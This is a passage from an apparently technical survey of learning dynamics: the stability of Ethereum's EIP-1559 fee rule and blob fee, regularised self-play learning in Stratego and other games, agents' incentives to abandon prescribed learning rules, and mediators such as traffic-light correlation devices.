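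A full block therefore raises the fee by 12.5% and an empty one lowers it by 12.5%, as *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* (2020) explains. Like the adaptive congestion toll, the rule doesn't require information about what anyone is willing to pay. But its step size d never shrinks, so the fee isn't guaranteed to settle.

### When the fee settles

Whether the fee converges depends on the price elasticity of demand, E. If the fee rises by 1% near equilibrium, the gas that users want falls by about E%.

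Suppose the fee is above its equilibrium level by a small fraction x. The next block then uses about E·x less gas than the target, as a fraction of the target, so the rule multiplies the fee by 1 − dEx. The new fee, relative to equilibrium, is

(1 + x)(1 − dEx) ≈ 1 + (1 − dE)x.

Each block thus multiplies the error by 1 − dE. The error shrinks to zero only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires dE to be below 2. With d = 1/8, the fee settles if E is below 16. Because the rule uses relative deviations, the target cancels out of this condition, so a larger blockchain, unlike a busier road, doesn't need a smaller step.

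The table follows a fee that starts 1% too high, when demand is proportional to the fee raised to the power −E.

| Blocks so far | Fee error, E = 12 | Fee error, E = 20 | Next block relative to target, E = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.0% | +1.0% | 82% |
| 1 | −0.4% | −1.3% | 129% |
| 2 | +0.2% | +2.3% | 63% |
| 3 | −0.1% | −2.4% | 163% |
| 4 | +0.1% | +5.2% | 36% |

With E = 20, the market ends up in a cycle where blocks alternate between about 181% and 26% of the target. The fee moves only between 3% below and 7% above equilibrium.

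It is not certain that Ethereum is stable. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In)stability of Adaptive Fee Mechanisms in Multi-Chain Systems*, conclude that it is, citing estimates of E from 9.09 to 16.29, with 12.45 preferred. The preferred estimate gives a factor of about −0.56, which is well within the stable range, but the highest estimate is just past the limit.

Anchuri and Mamageishvili (2026), in *Price Elasticity of Gas Demand on L1 and L2*, report an elasticity of only 0.006 for Ethereum in 2025, but they measure how the fee affects the gas a wallet uses in an hour when its number of transactions is held constant. The stability condition also counts users who respond to a slightly higher fee by waiting for the next block. Those users could easily make up most of the response, so the elasticity in that condition could be larger than 0.006.

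### Guaranteed convergence and chaos

E is high when many users value their transactions at nearly the same amount. *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which 3,000 transactions compete for each block, with a target of 500 and a limit of 1,000. Their values are evenly spaced from 200 to 230. At the equilibrium fee of 225, a 1% increase drives away 225 of the 500 transactions, so E is 45 and dE is about 5.6. The blocks swing between full and empty indefinitely even though demand never changes.

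The paper also proves that the fee converges from any starting point if d is small enough for the distribution of values. The threshold has a simple form when values are spread evenly over a range whose width is a fraction w of the median, and just enough transactions arrive to fill each block to its limit. Convergence is then certain if

d ≤ w(4 + w)/(2 + w)².

For d = 1/8, the values must span at least 13.8% of the median. The local condition, dE < 2, requires a span of more than 12.5% in the same market, so the guarantee for every starting point requires only a slightly wider span.

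For any step size d, Leonardos and colleagues construct a distribution of values that produces Li–Yorke chaos, so no step size is safe for every market. Drivers who overshoot can produce the same kind of chaos on two roads. The proof uses a theorem that a continuous rule of this type is chaotic if some starting point leads to two rises and then a fall back to the start or below it. Here is such a sequence for d = 1/8, with values spread evenly between 74.5 and 75.5.

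- The fee starts at 66.61. Everyone is willing to pay, the block is full, and the fee rises by 12.5% to 74.94.
- At that fee, 56% of users still want to transact. The block is 12% above target, and the fee rises by 1.5% to 76.06.
- Nobody will pay 76.06. The block is empty, and the fee falls by 12.5% to 66.56, just below where it began.

This is an extreme case, because the users' values differ by little more than 1%. Markets just past the stability limit may cycle regularly instead, like the one with E = 20. Even in a chaotic market, if demand is constant, the fee eventually stays within 12.5% of equilibrium because it can't overshoot by more than one step. Users can therefore predict roughly what they will pay, but the computers processing the blocks have to handle swings from empty to full.

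The paper's simulations suggest another cause of these swings. If computers keep transactions whose maximum fee is below the current fee, a backlog builds up and many of them become payable at once. Immediately discarding such transactions almost eliminated the swings. But Leonardos and colleagues found that this reduced producers' income, so they would have little reason to do it.

### The first weeks of data

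EIP-1559 took effect on 5 August 2021. *Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon* (Reijsbergen, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) examined the blocks up to 23 August and found the step size too large at some times and too small at others.

During one calm stretch of 450 blocks, the base fee stayed between 25 and 35 gwei, but block sizes swung between empty and full. Some of this was intended, since the *EIP 1559 FAQ* describes the reform as turning some fee volatility into block size volatility. But nearly a quarter of all blocks in the sample were more than 95% full, a large share for a system meant to keep blocks half full on average.

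The opposite problem appeared on 14 August, when a sale of digital collectibles drew a rush of buyers. The average price that users offered rose from 41 gwei to 1,360 gwei within two blocks. At 12.5% a block, the base fee needs 30 full blocks, or about six minutes, to rise that much. Until it caught up, buyers competed through tips, which brought back the first-price auction. One block's producer earned almost 46 ether, compared with about 2 for a typical block.

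### A good average without convergence

The block size limit prevents any single block from overloading the network's computers, but their long-run workload depends on the average block size. Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues (2022) proved in *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* that this average lies between the target and 6.27% above it, whether the fee settles, cycles or behaves chaotically.

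The proof relies on the fee staying within bounds. Its rises and falls must therefore nearly cancel over a long period, so the average change in its logarithm approaches zero. A full block multiplies the fee by 1.125 and an empty one by 0.875. One of each multiplies it by 0.984, so equal numbers of full and empty blocks would drive the fee towards zero. If every block is either full or empty, 53.13% of them must be full to stop the fee drifting, and the average block is then 6.27% above target. Smaller swings produce a smaller excess, and the excess disappears only if the fee settles. In the cycle with E = 20, the average block is 3.8% above target.

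The result holds even when demand varies, as long as the equilibrium fee stays within some fixed range. As in matching pennies, the average can be nearly right without convergence.

Blocks on Ethereum were about 2.9% above target on average until September 2022, when the network changed how it chooses block producers and began adding blocks at regular intervals. The excess then fell to about 2.0%. Expanding the logarithm shows that the excess is roughly d/2 times the average squared deviation from target, so even a 2% excess means that blocks typically missed the target by more than half its size. This calculation can't separate swings in block size caused by the rule from those caused by random demand, so it is compatible with both the paper's view that chaos is the normal condition and the later view of Zhou and colleagues that Ethereum is stable.

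An exponential version of the rule removes the excess. It multiplies the fee by 1.125 raised to the power of the block's relative deviation from the target, so an empty block exactly reverses the fee change from a full one and the average block size equals the target. But it does little to prevent cycles, because the same derivation as before gives an error factor of 1 − E·ln 1.125, which raises the limit on E only from 16 to about 17.

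### Letting the step size vary

Because the best step size differs between calm periods and rushes, Reijsbergen and colleagues proposed that the protocol adjust d as well as the fee. Their method borrows from the way computers control congestion on the Internet. After each block, the protocol calculates how full the last eight blocks were on average. If that average is below 25% or above 75%, the fee is probably far from equilibrium, and the protocol adds 0.025 to d. Otherwise it multiplies d by 0.95. It keeps d between 0.0125 and 1.

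Blocks that alternate between full and empty average 50% full over eight blocks, so the adjustment size d shrinks and the alternation fades. At the minimum d, the fee is stable for any E below 160. During a rush, eight nearly full blocks push d up. In a simulation of the 14 August sale, d rose above 0.45.

| Rule | Average block, % of limit | Blocks more than 95% full |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.0625 | 50.5% | 18.6% |
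| d = 0.125 | 51.0% | 23.2% |
| d = 0.25 | 52.0% | 26.4% |
| variable d | 50.1% | 4.7% |

These figures come from simulations covering the whole period after the launch. They support the idea well, but the exact numbers less strongly, because the simulations drew users' bids around historical prices and real users might bid differently under a different rule.

A variable step would also make the fee easier to manipulate and harder to forecast. A group that controls most block production could drive the base fee towards zero by producing empty blocks, and a step size that grows after empty blocks would speed this up. Reijsbergen and colleagues left that threat for later work. Forecasting would be harder because the fee could double with every block at a step size of d = 1. *The Economic Security of Exponential EIP-1559* (2026) notes that wallets rely on a known maximum increase when they suggest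 fees.

Zhou and colleagues report that blockchains in the Polkadot system use steps as small as 0.000075. On Moonbeam, a Polkadot chain with a step of 0.004, the base fee hardly moved in the busiest blocks, and almost all the variation in price came from tips. Chains in the Cosmos system use steps close to Ethereum's, but users there can start a transaction on one chain that finishes on another many blocks later. The second chain's fee then affects demand only after a delay, and it keeps moving in the meantime. If all of a chain's demand responds one block late, dE has to be below 1 instead of 2. With a delay of five blocks, the limit is about 0.28.

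In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, such links shrank the safe range of step sizes by up to 85%, and one unstable chain could destabilise others whose own settings were safe. The real Cosmos chains have not yet oscillated this way, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to low demand.

### The rule in 2026

Ethereum still uses d = 1/8. According to the analytics site growthepie, block producers have gradually voted to double the block limit to 60 million gas, with a target of 30 million. The next upgrade, Glamsterdam, will change how much gas some operations require. *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the upgrade was still on test networks in December.

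Ethereum now also charges a separate fee for blobs, which are large packages of data. Their main buyers are rollups, networks that process transactions elsewhere and record the results on Ethereum. Since January 2026, the target has been 14 blobs per block and the maximum 21. The blob fee follows an exponential rule, which *Generalized base fee update fraction* writes in a general form:

new fee = old fee × 1.125^(2 × (blobs used − target) / maximum).

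With the current numbers, a full block raises the fee by 8.2% and an empty one lowers it by 14.5%.

The blob fee worked poorly because demand responded too little to it. Rollups also pay the ordinary base fee for the transactions that carry their blobs, and when that cost dominates, the blob fee barely affects their demand. E is then close to zero and the error factor close to 1, so errors in the fee hardly shrink with each adjustment. In quiet periods the blob fee fell to its minimum of 1 wei, a billionth of a gwei. Rising from there to 1 gwei would take 264 full blocks at the current rate, or about 53 minutes.

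The Fusaka upgrade of December 2025 therefore introduced a reserve price for blobs, linked to the ordinary base fee. *EIP 7918 return* (2025) explains that users hardly notice a fee of 1 wei even if it rises a thousandfold, and that a price can regulate demand only if it affects what people do. Under *EIP-7918*, the blob fee stops falling whenever it is below the reserve price, however few blobs rollups buy.

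*Do Rollups Self-Organize?* (2026) trained simulated rollups under the blob rule by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, with a target of three blobs per block and no reserve price. The rollups settled at an average of 3.32 blobs per block. They exceeded the target because each training episode restarted the fee at 1 wei, and the fee can rise only while rollups buy more than the target. No theorem guarantees that independent learners of this kind converge, so the result may not hold for other learning rules or patterns of demand.

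## Regularised learning in Stratego and other two-player games

Ethereum's designers chose how the fee adjusts but not how users learn to bid. A developer who trains a program by having it play copies of itself has more control, because the developer writes the learning rule for both sides. The developer can therefore stop the cycling without changing the real game's payoffs.

### A penalty that turns the spiral inwards

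Two players who use multiplicative weights in matching pennies spiral away from equilibrium. The developer can reverse this by penalising each player for being predictable. The usual measure is entropy, which is highest when a strategy spreads its probability evenly. Adding t times the entropy to a player's objective gives an action with probability p a bonus of −t·ln p, which is larger for rarer actions. The learning rule then multiplies p by exp(h × (payoff − t·ln p)), where h is the step size. In terms of log-odds of heads, each player first multiplies its old value by 1 − ht and then takes the usual step:

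- a → (1 − ht)a + 2h·tanh(b/2),
- b → (1 − ht)b − 2h·tanh(a/2).

Near the equilibrium, 2·tanh(b/2) is approximately b. If we square both new values and add them, the cross terms cancel, and a² + b² is multiplied by (1 − ht)² + h² each round. Play spirals inwards if this factor is below 1, which means that h²(1 + t²) must be less than 2ht, or

h < 2t/(1 + t²).

Without a penalty, no positive step size satisfies this condition. With t = 0.1, the limit is about 0.198, so a step of 0.1 is small enough. The distance from equilibrium then shrinks by about 0.5% a round, whereas without the penalty it would grow by about 0.5%. If the matching player starts at 60% heads and its opponent at 50%, the matching player's peak falls to about 57%, 55% and 54% over the next three circuits. After 1,000 rounds, both players are within a tenth of a percentage point of one half. With t = 0.05, the limit is just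 under 0.1, so a step of 0.1 is slightly too large.

### The penalty also moves the resting point

In matching pennies, the penalty happens to pull both players towards the equilibrium, where they mix evenly. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) use a biased version of the game in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*. The matching player earns 1 if both coins show heads, 2 if both show tails and nothing if they differ, and the mismatching player loses the same amount. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads two-thirds of the time.

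With the penalty, play settles where each player's log-odds of heads, multiplied by t, equal the extra payoff that player gets from heads. Solving these two equations gives the following results for h = 0.1.

| Penalty t | Change in distance from the resting point, per round | Matching player, heads | Mismatching player, heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 0.1 | −0.8% | 64.1% | 68.6% |
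| 0.5 | −4.7% | 53.4% | 68.9% |
| 1 | −9.7% | 47.8% | 63.8% |

A heavier penalty makes play settle faster but on a worse strategy. At t = 0.5, an opponent who noticed the matching player's habits could limit that player to 0.53 a round by always showing heads, although the player's equilibrium strategy guarantees 0.67. Game theorists call the amount a player can lose this way its exploitability.

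### Moving the reference

The entropy penalty is a special case of a more general penalty for moving away from a reference strategy. For entropy, the reference strategy gives every action the same probability. *Regularised Nash dynamics* removes the bias by repeatedly changing the reference strategy, in three steps.

1. Choose a reference strategy for each player and subtract t·ln(p/r) from the payoff of each action, where p is its current probability and r its probability under the reference. Add the opponent's penalty to the player's own payoff, so that the game stays zero-sum.
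2. Let both players learn until they reach the resting point of this altered game.
3. Make that resting point the new reference, and start again.

In the biased game with t = 0.5, starting from an even reference, the first resting point is 53.4% heads for the matching player and 68.9% for its opponent, as in the table. The next three are 63.1% and 73.3%, then 68.7% and 70.9%, then 69.5% and 67.3%. The distance from equilibrium falls by about 40% each time, and after a dozen references both players are within 0.1 percentage points of two-thirds heads.

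If the resting point is the same as the reference, the penalty and its slope are both zero there, so the players would stay there even without the penalty and must be at an equilibrium of the original game.

The remaining step is to show that each resting point is closer to equilibrium than the last. Suppose both players moved slightly from the resting point towards their equilibrium strategies. In a zero-sum game, their combined gain in ordinary payoffs can't be negative, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least the value of the game. Neither player gains from this move once the penalty is included, so the penalty can't fall along the way. Moving towards equilibrium therefore doesn't bring the players back towards the reference, so the resting point already lies on the equilibrium's side of the reference. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to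 prove that the distance to equilibrium strictly falls with every new reference until the players reach equilibrium. The proof assumes that the game has an equilibrium that gives every action some probability.

The method comes from *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020). The paper extended the cycling result to games with several moves and hidden information, then showed that altering the rewards could stop the cycling.

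### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, studied a closely related rule called *magnetic mirror descent*. Each player picks the strategy that maximises its expected payoff, minus t times the distance from a fixed reference (the magnet), minus 1/h times the distance from its current strategy. For two actions, this works out as

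new log-odds = (old log-odds + ht × reference log-odds + h × payoff gap) / (1 + ht).

With an even reference, the player divides its old log-odds by 1 + ht, whereas the simpler rule multiplies them by 1 − ht. The rules differ only slightly, in their step size.

The guarantee covers every two-player zero-sum game and any starting point that gives every action some probability. If h is at most t/L², where L measures how strongly incentives respond to changes in strategy, each round multiplies the distance to the resting point by at most 1/(1 + ht). In matching pennies L is 1, so h can be as large as t.

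With a fixed even reference, the players reach a quantal response equilibrium, in which better actions are more likely but worse ones keep some probability. Holeček and Lisý (2026) stress in *NashDreamer* that regularised Nash dynamics converges to a Nash equilibrium, while magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet and a fixed penalty stays exploitable by some minimum amount. A developer can remove this bias either by moving the magnet or by letting t shrink towards zero. If t shrinks, h has to shrink too, because the largest stable step near equilibrium is about 2t when t is small.

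A fixed reference helps when an agent already has a good strategy and the aim is to refine it without damaging it. Kubicek and colleagues proved that if the reference has exploitability ε, the resting point is within a distance of ε/t of the reference. They use this result to let a trained agent keep learning during a match. In Battleship, agents that did so won over 80% of games against agents that didn't. However, the corresponding bound on exploitability is loose. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and t = 1, it allows exploitability to rise from ε = 0.01 to 0.21.

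### Alternatives without a penalty

The main alternative is optimistic learning, in which players extrapolate the latest change in payoffs, as the forecasting pennies players did. It uses no reference strategy, so the resting point doesn't move. Researchers proved in 2019 that optimistic multiplicative weights converges in two-player zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium, and in 2021 that its distance from the equilibrium falls by a constant percentage each round. That percentage depends on the game and can be tiny.

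Forecasts work less well if the payoffs are noisy, because the latest change may be mostly noise. Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, give this as a weakness of optimistic methods. They also criticise penalties, because a developer has to choose the penalty's weight and how often to change the reference, and good choices depend on payoffs that may be unknown or changing.

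One proposed alternative to regularisation is an older rule named after George Brown, John von Neumann and John Nash. Each player shifts probability towards the actions that currently earn more than its average payoff, in proportion to the excess. In continuous time, this rule converges in zero-sum games without a regularisation penalty. If payoffs are noisy, play settles in a region around the equilibrium whose size depends on the amount of noise. In rock-paper-scissors with changing payoffs, the rule stayed closer to equilibrium than a regularised one did. That experiment was small, but payoffs also change in real markets.

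### From DeepNash to superhuman play

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until it fights. There are more than 10³³ ways to arrange one side, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker, so the methods that had beaten professional poker players were impractical for Stratego. A good player also has to randomise, because a predictable arrangement reveals where the flag is.

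In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) combined regularised Nash dynamics with a neural network to build DeepNash. They illustrate the method with ordinary matching pennies, starting from a reference of 99.9% heads for both players and a penalty of 0.2. The first resting point is 89.6% heads for one player and 26.3% for the other. The same equations give roughly 47% and 39% for the second resting point, and 48% and 50% for the third.

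At full scale, DeepNash trained for a fixed number of steps before each change of reference policy, rather than until its strategy completely stopped changing. Its network gave every legal move some probability, even terrible ones, so the developers filtered out very unlikely moves during training and play. DeepNash beat existing Stratego programs in over 97% of games. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon, which put it third in the site's rankings.

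Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues later argued in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that this result overstated DeepNash's strength. Many of the best players had left Gravon by then, and its opponents didn't know they were facing a program whose fixed strategy they could probe for weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including defeats by most of the highest-ranked players it met.

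The Stratego system Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and he earned $100 for each win, so he had the opportunity and a reason to look for weaknesses. The result is therefore better evidence that the strategy is hard to exploit than a win rate against unsuspecting opponents would be, though nobody can calculate its exploitability in a game this large.

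Ataraxos keeps a fixed reference, which picks moves at random, and gradually reduces the penalty. It uses a strong penalty and large updates early in training, then a weak penalty and small updates later, as the stability condition for matching pennies requires. When the developers reduced the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first, then became predictable and stopped learning. When they reduced it too slowly, its play stayed underdeveloped.

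The penalty also matters during a match, when Ataraxos makes one extra learning update before each move. This update raised its rating from 2095 to 2218 points, but lowered it to 1733 without the penalty term that keeps the update close to the trained strategy.

Training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash, and took about 160 million games instead of 5.5 billion. Better damping explains only part of the saving, because the developers also wrote a very fast simulator and trained only on the moves that mattered most to the result.

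Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used an even simpler method for an online war game with hidden territory. One network controlled both players and was trained with a standard algorithm that caps the size of each update, plus an entropy bonus. After a week of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. A running average of the network's parameters consistently played better than the latest version, so the network's strategy was probably still fluctuating.

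Learning is harder still in poker and many markets, because bets and prices can take almost any value. In *Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) had the agent learn a weighted mix of a few bell curves over possible bets, and penalised changes to the curves and their weights. In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, an agent trained on one graphics processor played about as well as Slumbot, an improved version of the program that won the 2018 computer poker competition.

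DeepNash's strong play doesn't prove that the moving reference is essential. Yu and colleagues point to a 2025 benchmark in which regularised Nash dynamics did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning with a simple penalty. They suspected that DeepNash's update method was the cause. When they combined a moving reference with a standard method, exploitability in small test games was as low as or lower than that of earlier methods. Their convergence proof covers exact calculations but not their neural-network version.

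### Outside two-player zero-sum games

The proof that a moving reference works relies on one player's loss being the other's gain. Without that property, a small penalty may not be enough to make play settle. An example is the three-player game from Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility theorem, in which each player wants to differ from the next one in a circle. Near its equilibrium, multiplicative weights with step size h makes small differences between the players grow at a rate of h/4, while an entropy penalty of strength t shrinks them at a rate of ht. Play therefore settles only if t is above ¼, however small the steps, whereas any positive penalty was enough in matching pennies.

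A heavier penalty causes a different problem in this game. If t is above ½, each new reference is further from equilibrium than the last, by about 15% at t = 1. This happens because a heavy penalty keeps each resting point close to its reference, so the references move outward along almost the same path that players would follow without a penalty. The method works near this equilibrium only if t is between ¼ and ½, and a developer who didn't know the payoffs couldn't know that range.

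*Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) proves a convergence guarantee for optimistic learning in harmonic games, a class that includes games with many players. It uses a broader definition of these games, which allows the gains and losses from switching strategies to be weighted before they cancel out. Under a mild condition and with small enough steps, the distance between the players' strategies and a Nash equilibrium shrinks by at least a constant percentage per round. The starting point determines which equilibrium they reach. If payoffs are sums of two-player interactions, the players' strategies move away from equilibrium under the same rules without optimism.

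Most games have both harmonic and potential parts, and convergence in each type of game separately doesn't imply convergence in a mixture. No general result covers games with many players whose interests are partly shared and partly opposed, as in most markets. Ataraxos also set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and in *dou dizhu*, in which two players team up against a third, but no general theorem extends these successes beyond the particular games.

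The guarantees above also assume that a player knows what each of its actions would have earned, but a seller usually learns only what its actual price earned. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Harder Path* that in zero-sum games where agents see only their own payoffs, the exploitability of the strategies in use can't be guaranteed to shrink faster than T^(−1/4) over T rounds. The exploitability of the average strategies can shrink at a rate of T^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, reaching an exploitability of 0.01 takes about 10,000 rounds for the averages and 100 million for the strategies in use.

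Convergence slows because, as one player approaches its equilibrium strategy, the other player's actions earn nearly the same amount, which makes it harder for the other player to learn from its payoffs which action is better. If agents can also see each other's actions, they can estimate the whole payoff table and recover the faster rate. A platform could therefore speed up convergence by publishing participants' actions, although in a pricing market this would also make collusion easier.

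### Would an independent owner keep the penalty?

In self-play, one developer controls every copy, and no copy has an owner who would profit from changing the rule. Separate owners might.

In the biased pennies game with t = 0.5, the matching player earns 0.658 a round at the resting point. If its owner drops the penalty and the opponent keeps its own, play still settles when h = 0.1, and the matching player earns 0.667. The owner can do better by switching off learning. If the program shows heads with a fixed probability of 61%, the opponent's penalised learning settles at 58% heads, and the matching player earns 0.681.

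The mismatching player, by contrast, would raise its average loss from 0.658 to 0.667 by dropping its penalty, because the opponent would then settle on its equilibrium strategy. But it too can gain by switching off learning and playing heads a fixed 72% of the time, which cuts its loss to 0.653. Both owners therefore have some reason to abandon the prescribed rule, though the gains are small.

The gain from abandoning a prescribed learning rule can be much larger when the game isn't zero-sum. Suppose a supplier chooses high or low quality and a buyer chooses a large or small order. The buyer wants a large order only if quality is high. The supplier earns 10 from high quality and 11 from low quality if the order is large, or ½ and 1 if it is small. If both use fictitious play, the supplier always chooses low quality, the buyer learns to place small orders, and the supplier earns 1. If the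 supplier commits to high quality, the buyer learns to place large orders and the supplier earns 10. Replacing 10 and 11 with larger numbers can make the gain as large as we like. The buyer benefits too, so abandoning a prescribed rule isn't always harmful.

In *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games*, Bajaj, Das and colleagues (2024) measured this temptation as the most an agent can earn by deviating, divided by what it earns by following the rule. They proved that this ratio can be arbitrarily large, depending on the game, for both fictitious play and regret matching, a rule that favours actions the agent regrets not having played. The best deviation isn't necessarily a more sophisticated algorithm. *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (2026) reports experiments in which players didn't consistently earn more by using an algorithm with a stronger regret guarantee,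 mainly because the algorithms learned at different speeds.

Rules designed to maximise everyone's total payoff are especially vulnerable. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) examines one such rule, in which each agent sees only its own actions and payoffs. A contented agent almost always repeats its action but occasionally experiments with another, while a discontented agent picks at random. Higher payoffs make contentment more likely. In a broad class of games, if every agent follows the rule and experiments are rare enough, the agents spend nearly all their time at the joint actions with the highest total payoff.

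The setting b determines how strongly low payoffs keep an agent from becoming content. If one agent uses a b twice as high as everyone else's, the group ends up maximising a total in which that agent's payoff counts double. For example, in one prisoner's dilemma, both players earn 0.5 if they cooperate and 0.2 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 0.8 and the other player nothing. With equal settings, both cooperate. If one player doubles its b, mutual cooperation scores 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, but defecting alone scores 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. That player therefore ends up defecting while the other keeps cooperating.

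A designer could block this trick by setting everyone's b to the maximum, but that would not solve the general problem. Shah and Marden proved that for any rule that maximises total payoff using only this private information, there is a game in which some player gains by switching to another rule.

Bajaj and colleagues propose punishment as a remedy. Their modified versions of fictitious play and regret matching behave normally until the other agent departs from the rule, then switch permanently to the strategy that most limits that agent's payoff. Under certain conditions, neither agent gains by deviating. But each agent must be able to see the other's actions and payoffs. Bajaj and colleagues proved that without this information, there are games in which no algorithm can keep the gain from deviating below any fixed ratio. Competing firms rarely see each other's profits, so enforcing a learning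 rule between them would probably require an outsider who can inspect the agents' behaviour.

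## A mediator that advises and pays learning agents

An outsider who can't inspect agents' code or dictate how they learn can influence them by recommending actions or offering money. Game theorists call this outsider a mediator. Some mediators also act for players who delegate to them, but the ones here leave every decision to the agents. In some games, advice alone is enough to steer the agents, and it costs the mediator nothing.

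### A traffic light as an adviser

Two drivers reach a crossing at the same moment, and each can go or stop. *Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure* (Im, Fridovich-Keil and Topcu, 2026) gives them these costs, with driver 1's cost first. A negative cost is a benefit.

| | Driver 2 goes | Driver 2 stops |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 goes | 5, 5 | −1, 1 |
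| Driver 1 stops | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |

If one driver is sure to go, the other does best to stop, so there are two pure equilibria, each favouring one driver. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each driver goes a third of the time. They then collide one time in nine, both wait four times in nine, and each loses 1 on average.

A traffic light that tosses a fair coin to decide which driver gets green and which gets red does better. A driver who sees green has a cost of −1 for going and 1 for stopping. A driver who sees red knows that the other has green, so the cost is 1 for stopping and 5 for going. Obeying the light is therefore in each driver's interest, and each has an average cost of 0. The light is a real example of the adviser in the definition of correlated equilibrium, and game theorists call it a correlation device.

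The coordinator can also choose other probabilities for the lights. Let a be the probability that both drivers see green, b that only driver 1 does, c that only driver 2 does, and d that neither does. Driver 1 obeys a green light if going costs no more than stopping, which means 5a − b ≤ a + b, or 2a ≤ b. It obeys a red light if stopping costs no more than going, which means c + d ≤ 5c − d, or d ≤ 2c. Driver 2's conditions are the same with b and c swapped. These conditions and the drivers' total cost, 10a + 2d, are linear in the four probabilities, so the coordinator can use linear programming to find the correlated equilibrium with the lowest total cost.

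Here the total cost is lowest whenever exactly one driver sees green. Suppose the coordinator instead wants both drivers to stop as often as possible, so that pedestrians can cross. It can't always show red to both, because each driver would then go. At most, it can show red to both drivers half the time and green to each driver alone a quarter of the time. A driver who sees red then faces a one-in-three chance that the other has green. Going would cost 5 × ⅓ − 1 × ⅔ = 1, the same as stopping.

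### Advice from a coordinator that doesn't know the payoffs

A driver who sees red at the pedestrian crossing is indifferent between obeying and disobeying. Such indifference is common because linear programming finds solutions at the edge of what the constraints allow. If the coordinator has slightly misjudged the drivers' costs, some drivers will run the red light.

*Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria for Robust Noncooperative Coordination* (Im, Topcu and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) addresses this by requiring that each recommendation remain worth following with a chosen probability. Suppose the coordinator's error about what a driver saves by disobeying follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. By the coordinator's estimate, disobeying must be worse than obeying by at least 1.28σ for 90% confidence and 2.33σ for 99%. At the crossing, with σ = 0.5, the largest share of time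 with both lights red falls from 50% to 39% at 90% confidence and to 31% at 99%.

More confidence therefore leaves the coordinator less room to pursue its own aim. Im and colleagues simulated three queues of air taxis competing for two landing sites. At intermediate confidence levels, the cost after agents had decided whether to obey was 30–35% lower than with advice that treated the cost estimates as exact. At very high confidence, agents rarely disobeyed, but the cost rose again because the advice had become too cautious. The coordinator can also reduce its uncertainty. Information about an agent's costs is most useful when the coordinator is very unsure of them, often gives the recommendation in question, and could do much better if that agent were more willing to obey.

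The linear program gets harder to solve as agents are added, because it needs a probability for every joint action, and n agents with m actions each have mⁿ of them. In an airport simulation from the paper with the crossing example, airlines decide which aircraft leave the gate, and a coordinator recommends a choice every four minutes. With nine aircraft waiting, the full program took longer than four minutes to solve. The paper's shortcut considers only pure equilibria that remain equilibria despite the uncertainty, at the chosen confidence level, and mixes the best of them. It took well under four minutes with 14 aircraft, and in busy periods it caused less delay than first come, first served. When the shortcut left out the uncertainty, at least one airline disobeyed the recommendation in 10–20% of trials.

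The shortcut can miss the best advice. At the crossing, each pure equilibrium lets one driver go, so no mixture of them ever stops both drivers for pedestrians. A game may also have no suitable pure equilibrium. In the simulations, the equilibria were found by checking every joint action, which would become impractical at a much larger airport.

*Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the coordinator starts out knowing nothing about the agents' payoffs. It recommends actions, sees what the agents do and adjusts. How much it can learn depends on how agents depart from its recommendations. If they always switch to their best alternative, the coordinator learns only which action is best for them, and can't tell apart some games with different incentives. If they sometimes pick any action at least as good as the recommended one, the coordinator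 can eventually work out everything about their payoffs that affects their choices.

In both cases, the coordinator can learn to give advice that agents follow. Alanqary and colleagues measure its failures by the total amount that agents could gain from disobeying over all rounds. Their bound on this total grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so it only doubles between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000. But the bound is also proportional to the number of joint actions, which is 10 billion for ten agents with ten actions each. The agents in this model also know the distribution that the coordinator draws from and calculate their replies to it, whereas learning agents would have to discover from experience whether to follow the advice. A coordinator can also score well on this measure by giving advice that agents obey but that leads to poor outcomes.

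Another, more basic limit is that agents may ignore the advice. In the prisoner's dilemma, neither player will ever follow a recommendation to cooperate. Even where good advice is a correlated equilibrium, each agent follows it only if it expects the others to do so, so agents that have already learned to ignore the mediator have no reason to start following it.

### Promises that cost almost nothing

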